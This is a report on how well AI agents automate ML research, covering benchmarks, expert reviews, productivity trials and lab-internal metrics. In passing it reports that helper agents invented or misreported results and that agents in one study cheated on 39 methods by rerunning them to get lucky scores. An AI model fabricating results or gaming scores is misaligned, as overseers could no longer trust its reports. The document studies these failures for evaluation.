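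A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the fast pace. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than from direct measurements. Part of the gap may also come from whose hours are used to measure the tasks. If OpenAI's hours are those of staff who know the code, the contractors' slowness alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. That would leave a factor of roughly two to seven for messier tasks and errors in the conversion. Slower growth would damage the forecasts more than a constant gap, since it would push the dates back further every year, but four months is a short period for measuring growth.

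### Benchmarks made from ML research

Most of METR's tasks are ordinary software work. Five other benchmarks consist partly or entirely of tasks that ML researchers do, and they differ in how much of an experiment the agent has to carry out.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven engineering problems, such as making a training program faster. The agent starts with a working solution and has to improve its score. In METR's original trial, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. People made better use of extra time, mostly because agents made their easy gains early. RE-Bench is now part of the time horizon tasks, where each problem counts as eight hours long. A 12-hour horizon implies a 56% chance of matching the average person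 on a typical eight-hour task, so the human lead at eight hours has probably gone.

CORE-Bench tests the most mechanical part of research, running a paper's code and reproducing its results. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the benchmark's usual agent software and 78% with Anthropic's, and correcting mistakes in the automatic marking raised the second score to 95%. The model was the same throughout, so a trend line through such scores partly reflects the agent software and the quality of the marking.

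PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate 20 ML papers by writing the code themselves. A language model marks their work against 8,316 items across the papers. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2025, the best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had ML doctorates or were studying for them scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 461 experiments from 51 papers. The agent gets the research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model compares each part with the original paper, another check screens for cheating such as invented data, and a program tests whether the code runs. The best agents of early 2025 scored 20 to 35% on individual parts such as design or code,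 but got everything right in only 0.5% of experiments.

Such a low figure is easy to misread because success requires several parts to be right at once. Suppose an experiment has four parts, and each goes right independently with the same probability. At 30% per part, all four go right 0.8% of the time. At 80% per part, they all go right 41% of the time, and at 90%, 66% of the time. Improving each part can therefore raise the total from almost nothing to about half, and a trend line through the early totals would miss that rise.

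*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the most to the agent. Each of its 20 tasks consists of a problem, such as judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, a dataset and a measure of success. The agent gets no starting code and has to come up with an approach, train a model and improve it. Agents beat the best published human result on 4 tasks. The models tested included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old when the results came out in February 2026, so current agents would probably succeed on more tasks.

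| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | A working solution to improve | Experts with the same time | People ahead from eight hours (2024) |
| CORE-Bench | A paper's code and data | The paper's results | 95% (December 2025) |
| PaperBench | The paper alone | 41% on three papers | 21% on all 20 (2025) |
| EXP-Bench | A question, a method and partial code | The paper's experiment | 0.5% fully correct (2025) |
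| AIRS-Bench | A problem, data and a measure | Best published result | Beaten on 4 of 20 (February 2026) |

All five benchmarks still have an answer or a score that someone fixed in advance, even AIRS-Bench, which lets the agent choose its method. Lupidi and colleagues began with about 100 candidate tasks and kept 20, partly to make the benchmark practical to run and accurate to score. They also point out that each attempt takes so much computing that researchers struggle to run enough of them for statistically sound results. Leaked answers are another worry, since language models train on much of the internet, which may include the papers.

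### Epoch AI's S-curves

A benchmark score usually can't exceed 100%, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* therefore extends the trends on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, speeds up and levels off near a maximum. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs in open-source programs that an agent has to fix so that the project's tests pass.

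The formula resembles METR's, with the date in place of the task length. If *c* is the maximum score, *t*₀ the date at which the score is halfway there and *k* the speed, then

score = *c* / (1 + e^(−*k* × (*t* − *t*₀)))

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year and the maximum is 100%. The odds of success have quadrupled, from 1:4 to 1:1. If they keep quadrupling every year, the score will be 80% after one more year, 94% after two and 98% after three. Any benchmark that is half solved in 2025 and follows a curve like this will be close to 100% well before 2030, so a forecast of its 2030 score provides little information, and it is more useful to forecast the year it will get close to 100%.

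That year depends on the maximum possible score, which nobody knows until scores approach it. If a tenth of the tasks have faulty tests, the true maximum may be 90%. The curve through the same two points then gives 76% after the next year instead of 80%. That difference is hard to notice, but the curve levels off ten points lower. The maximum is even less certain on RE-Bench. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, but an agent can score above 1, so whoever fits the curve has to choose a maximum.

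Progress since the forecast has been fast. In November 2025, two months after *AI in 2030* came out, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI expected that by 2030, AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language. By March 2026, as Cotra notes, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer), which would take a person weeks or months. Both were imperfect and very precisely specified, and neither is scientific software. Still, the 2030 description already fits much of what agents can do when someone can specify the program exactly.

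Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that programs can verify answers in these subjects and that AI companies have focused their training on them, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Running out of tasks to measure

Extending the trend gets harder as agents improve, because it requires longer tasks. In its January 2026 set, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 15,000 hours of work, six times the human effort behind the original study. Agents' time horizon might double again before the results were ready.

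The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, mostly because of the new tasks. Weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated".

METR's reviews of individual models show the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model can do. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

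METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied more on other evidence. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task derived from the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The speedrun is real ML research, but it has a measurable target, which makes results easy to check. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

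The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI systems, and METR's staff graded the attempts. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimating a doubling time requires many tasks, many attempts and a consistent way to tell success from failure. When only an expert can judge success, grading each attempt takes the expert's time, and experts may disagree about the result.

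## Do experts judge the agents' research work to be good?

A program can grade code only on what someone has written a test for. The maintainers who look after a software project consider much more before merging new code into it. In August 2025, METR compared the two standards by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects without seeing the maintainers' tests. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

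| Defect | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the defects were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so passing was weak evidence that the rest of the work was good. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The issues had taken the maintainers 78 minutes, so delegating them could still save time if the review took less than 36 minutes. These are rough estimates by people who didn't maintain the projects. The sample is also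 small, so the result of none out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

The model is now old, but METR has repeated the comparison with newer ones. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after allowing for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Most of the tasks were small. The human patches for the same set of issues changed 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

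METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write better code. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections. Code quality also improved between models, and was the main difference between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests may also reject a correct solution because they were written for a different one. METR found this on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

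### Two research questions and six days for each

Repairing software is engineering, where the goal is usually clear. To test open-ended research, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, but weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper. An author of the original paper, who had already spent months on the problem, then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission.

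One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The alarm has to work on new data before anyone knows the right answers.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented AI chips and full web access, and could start other agents to help. The reviewers rejected both papers.

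| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw. Most colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five. The team found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment in its paper.

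The agents also began with sensible ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. They went wrong in their first experiments. In the personality project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the alarm project, it tried six approaches, mostly on artificially altered data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for building an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Agents are known to blame an idea when their code has failed, but here the code worked and the tests were too weak to show that the idea was bad.

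A separate AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, including that an agent had picked convenient personality traits by hand. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to design better experiments or start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

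In interviews, AI researchers often predicted that ideas would be harder to automate than engineering, but here the agents' first ideas were good enough. The agents lacked the judgement to tell whether an experiment had settled a question, which fits the minority view that validation is the hard part. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might one day be used to train this judgement. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer can recognise a good one or would reject everything.

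Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, since two failures alone are compatible with a true rate of up to 84%. But the low scores and the similar mistakes in other runs make such a high rate implausible. When the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, that agent used some more realistic data, but it too ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

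The reviewers weren't neutral either. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. David Africa said the personality paper missed the point of his team's work. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI research will soon begin to speed itself up. They disclosed this, and released the reviews and many of the logs so that others could judge for themselves.

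A larger test, graded by GPT-6 Astra instead of people, gave a similar result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes 135 papers that nine agents wrote as follow-ups to 15 recent studies in the computational and physical sciences. Only 21 passed the checks on research integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs, and none of those also passed the checks on completeness and scientific standard. The marking was strict, since a paper that failed one criterion failed that whole set of checks.

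### Research with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when its research had a built-in score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind. Each agent had up to 48 hours to propose a training method, apply it for about 30 minutes on one chip, receive a score and try again.

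Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks with a maximum score of 1. On each benchmark, the agents tried to close the gap between the untrained model and that maximum:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of its gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and the overall score is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

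Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved the score for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

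The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could revise theirs many times. The winning agent method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead was luck. If all 150 had been equally good, random variation would have put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A second experiment is stronger evidence for the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 without them, and both groups did about equally well.

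Even here, the score could miss damage to a model's general abilities. A method qualified only if it preserved them, but the tests were so small that a drop of about 10 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the methods were harmless and the results independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Some real damage is likely, and someone deciding whether to use these models might object to it, just as maintainers objected to code that had passed its tests.

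The agents sometimes cheated as well. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported as best.

### Choosing what to work on

The agents in that study didn't have to decide whether deception was worth studying or which benchmarks to use. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement with pairs of proposed AI safety projects, where the task is to pick the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and that the researchers felt strongly confident about.

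Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points on a test this small, so Claude Fable 5 was only about two standard deviations above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

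Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

However, nobody carried out the proposed projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have picked the better one. There is some evidence that AI can predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, but *TASTE* doesn't test this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

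### Does success follow checkability?

Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both gave Claude Opus 4.8 days to run ML experiments, and their results differed as the checkability argument predicts. The agents kept improving when they received a score after each attempt. When they had to judge their own progress, they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and spent the remaining days refining a weak result.

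Other results with automatic scores support the same conclusion. In an earlier project, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000. METR's comparison of tests and reviews is weaker evidence for it. Code that has passed its tests is bound to have fewer of the faults that tests detect, so most of its remaining faults will be ones that tests miss.

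But the two studies that used Opus 4.8 also differ in how much originality they required. Chen and colleagues' agents could win with familiar techniques, and 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach from the literature. A NeurIPS paper has to contribute something new. Beating ideas that people had developed in eight hours was also easier than matching a project that had taken months.

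The alarm project could be partly checked too, because an agent can test an alarm on old data with known answers. This agent did so, and its alarm did noticeably worse on real changes in the data than on artificial ones. But it lacked a well-chosen test, which people had already provided for the agents in the other study. Chen and colleagues propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. On that view, the hard part to automate is turning an open question into one with a trustworthy score.

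A direct test would give some agents the alarm question as it stands, and others the same question with a good set of real data and a program that scores each attempt. If the second group did much better, the missing score would be the likely reason the first group did worse. If both groups failed, that would suggest the problem was too hard for them.

### Inconsistent graders, flawed human work and newer models

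Expert grades are noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. This noise matters most for borderline work, so it probably doesn't explain overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from confident reviewers.

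Disagreement among experts is a bigger problem for *TASTE*. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because the preferences were clear. On ordinary proposals, there may be little expert consensus for a model to match.

Human researchers make mistakes too. Some published ML papers have failed to replicate, and METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their own projects had already accepted. It would therefore be unfair to demand flawless work from agents alone. But reviewers in the shadow evaluations complained mainly about poor experiments and unsupported conclusions, which are more serious than occasional slips. Kirgis and colleagues had no human group working under the same conditions. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same questions, six days and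 the same budget, and have graders mark all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

The models in these studies are also no longer the best available. More reasoning already helped in the shadow evaluations, where earlier trial runs with reasoning switched off produced papers too poor to send to the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but they planned further runs with stronger models. Newer models can plausibly do better, judging by their results on Epoch AI's staff work, though Claude Mythos 5 still made poor choices on METR's open-ended research task.

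## How much faster does work go when agents are used in practice?

An agent can complete a task without saving anyone time, because a person still has to describe the task and check the result. The most direct way to measure the time saved is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) compares two such trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, in early 2025, AI made the developers slower. The second, which began in August 2025, gave no reliable answer, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much larger figures from inside their own companies, but most of these measure how much work the agents do rather than how much faster research goes.

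### Slower with AI, though it felt faster

For the first trial, METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, dividing large projects into pieces that would take an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard.

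Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. If they meant that it had cut their time by a fifth, they thought a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 149 without it, when it would actually have taken 100. They therefore overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI by a factor of about 1.5.

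These developers had less to gain from AI than most people. When METR timed repairs to its own software, its maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. A maintainer who can fix a bug in 10 minutes loses time if it takes 12 minutes to instruct an AI and check its work, whereas a newcomer might save an hour or two. The models of early 2025 also needed far more correction than current ones, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect today. The developers' misjudgement still matters because companies still ask their staff how much faster AI makes them.

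### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

The second trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from more varied projects, some of them smaller and less mature.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
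| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

At face value, the results show that the returning developers were about 1.2 times as fast with AI and the new ones were hardly faster. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

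Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI and 4% less with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 19.3 hours with it, so AI nearly doubles the developer's speed. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%. But the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task without AI. In that case, AI made new work possible, and that work could be worth well below 20 hours of the developer's time.

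It had also become hard to record how much time developers spent on each task, because they often did something unrelated while an agent worked. Some produced work of a different quality with AI, for example with more or less documentation. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for some of the missing data. This raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. An alternative design would have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might decline to take part.

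### Five ways to measure from the inside

An AI company's systems already record what its staff do with agents, so it doesn't need volunteers to find out. But it has no comparison group doing the same research without AI. The table ranks the main measures from the least direct measure of research progress to the most direct.

| Measure | What an increase shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
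| Tokens and running time | Researchers use agents more | Whether the output is any good |
| Lines of code | More code goes into the company's programs | Whether anyone needed the code |
| Experiments run | Researchers carry out more tests | Whether the tests answer more questions |
| Tasks completed | Agents can do more of what people ask | Whether those tasks were holding research back |
| Rate of model improvement | Better models arrive sooner | Why they do |

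OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for an AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

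Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports a figure of 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is equivalent to almost two agents running day and night for each researcher. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

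Those 5.7 workdays don't amount to 5.7 times as much research, because an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much running time as one that spends the night finding a better training method. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) makes the same objection to treating the 3.1 figure as a multiple of scientific output.

### More code and more experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses unpublished company data to argue that AI is already speeding up the company's AI development. In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

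Part of this increase may come from AI writing longer code for the same work. In METR's first trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If Anthropic's code is longer by a similar factor, eight times as many lines means only about three to seven times as much working software. But longer code can't easily explain the jump from 2.5 to 8 times within six months, because AI was probably already writing most of the code when the jump began.

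Some of the extra code is probably also worth little. When a small tool or an extra test takes almost no effort, people ask for things they would never have written by hand. Much of a company's code also goes into products and does nothing to improve the next model. Eight is an average over everyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so it depends on who counts as a contributor and may be far from what a typical researcher experiences.

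Experiments are closer to what a researcher wants. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex, its coding agent, grew. But OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so its researchers would have run more experiments even without agents.

The count also gives every experiment equal weight. Confirming a gain as large as the random variation between runs takes about 16 runs per version. A team that switched from comparing single runs to this standard would do about 16 times as many runs to answer the same questions. Its answers would be far more reliable, but the count would exaggerate the improvement. Agents could also raise the count by botching experiments and repeating them.

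The same report includes an anecdote about office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of any shift to another human-run channel. This evidence may be more telling because waiting for a colleague to fix a broken system delays research directly. It suggests that agents have removed a bottleneck, though OpenAI doesn't say how much time researchers used to lose to it.

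### Half of the two-to-four-hour tasks

OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so we can't tell from this how much time the agents saved.

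The November figures give the share of tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reports that for tasks of two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March share for the shorter tasks.

These rates are much lower than time horizons alone would suggest. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a success curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.6's would complete about 83% of three-hour benchmark tasks. OpenAI's researchers presumably give agents less complete instructions than those in a benchmark, and many of their tasks require knowledge of the company's own systems.

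The success rate depends on which tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate and which ones the company leaves out. In September, OpenAI said it left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and its trend chart also omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the November figures also exclude unclear tasks, the true rate could be quite different. For example, if 40 of every 100 tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 60, or about 28 tasks, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on how many of the unclear tasks succeeded. The unclear tasks are probably the hardest to check, such as explaining a surprising result, so the published rate mostly describes research work that can be checked.

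Changes in what people delegate can also raise the rate. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models (runs finished models for users). If these were the only two kinds of task, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the total would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if agents improved at neither kind. OpenAI's researchers used agents noticeably more for monitoring in August than in January, according to the company's own count, which sorts agent output using Epoch AI's task list. Some of the increase since March may therefore come from better choices about what to delegate, but the data don't show how much.

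Anthropic has an index that estimates the share of work Claude leads, weighting each task by the human time it takes. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, so the index measures something short of full automation. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

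### Why monitoring succeeds more often than serving code

Agents don't always do best where results are easiest to check. Serving code did not have the higher success rate, even though an engineer can check it by comparing its output and speed with those of the old version. A report that a training run is healthy is harder to verify. While BLOOM-176B was training, its accuracy and loss looked normal for ten days although copies of its weights were drifting apart.

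The difference in difficulty is a better explanation. Monitoring mostly means reading logs and recognising familiar faults, and a person doing it may spend much of the time waiting. Code that serves models has to use particular chips efficiently and handle many users at once. This fits Owen's 2024 ranking, in which monitoring was among the easier stages to automate. The ranking was unclear on performance engineering, which includes much of the work on serving models.

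The measured gap may still be wider than the real one because some failures are easier to detect than others. Tests expose most faults in serving code, but a mistaken monitoring report can easily pass for a correct one. If agents really succeeded at monitoring 60% of the time and the classifier missed half of the failures, the measured success rate would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, close to the reported figure. Missed failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because if agents really succeeded at only 25% of both kinds of work, the classifier would have to miss 72% of monitoring failures to produce the reported figure.

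Agents that succeed on only 25% of attempts can also be useful for serving code, because they can try several times and tests can usually identify an attempt that worked. If four attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 68% of the time. That is how OpenAI could use a model to cut its serving costs by 20% even if most attempts at such work fail. The same success rate would be far less useful in monitoring, where someone would have to inspect the training run to find out which report was right.

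### What employees say

Both companies also ask their staff about AI's effect. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months' access to frontier agents. If the team shrank only for those three months, six people with agents would be worth at least as much as ten without them, so each would have to be about 1.7 times as productive. But nobody had to make the trade, and a manager who lost four colleagues might value them more highly.

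In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. The ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from humans. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

Anthropic's survey results have risen from one model to the next. In one of its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, the heaviest users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to *wunan's shortform*. A later survey about Claude Mythos gave a figure of 4x, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's effect as much as METR's developers did in 2025, a reported gain of 2x would be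 about 1.3x, and a gain of 4x would be about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether that correction applies, since Anthropic's staff have stronger tools and much more practice with them.

Respondents may also have had different quantities in mind. When it released Mythos, Anthropic also said that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. That statement and the respondents' estimates can both be true, because progress depends on more than each person's output. Redwood Research would like Anthropic to define exactly what it is estimating, publish what its leaders believe, and perhaps let outsiders survey the staff.

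Survey answers matter most when a company relies on them to decide whether a model is safe. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 risk report, using the survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the report in May and criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With 16 respondents, a single answer changes the result by six percentage points. Anthropic's report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

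METR judged that the evidence in the report didn't support Anthropic's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and no one had publicly reported the model automating one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey itself and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

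### How fast the models improve

The rate at which models improve is the closest of the five measures to research progress, because all this work aims to produce better models. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best public estimate of that rate. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

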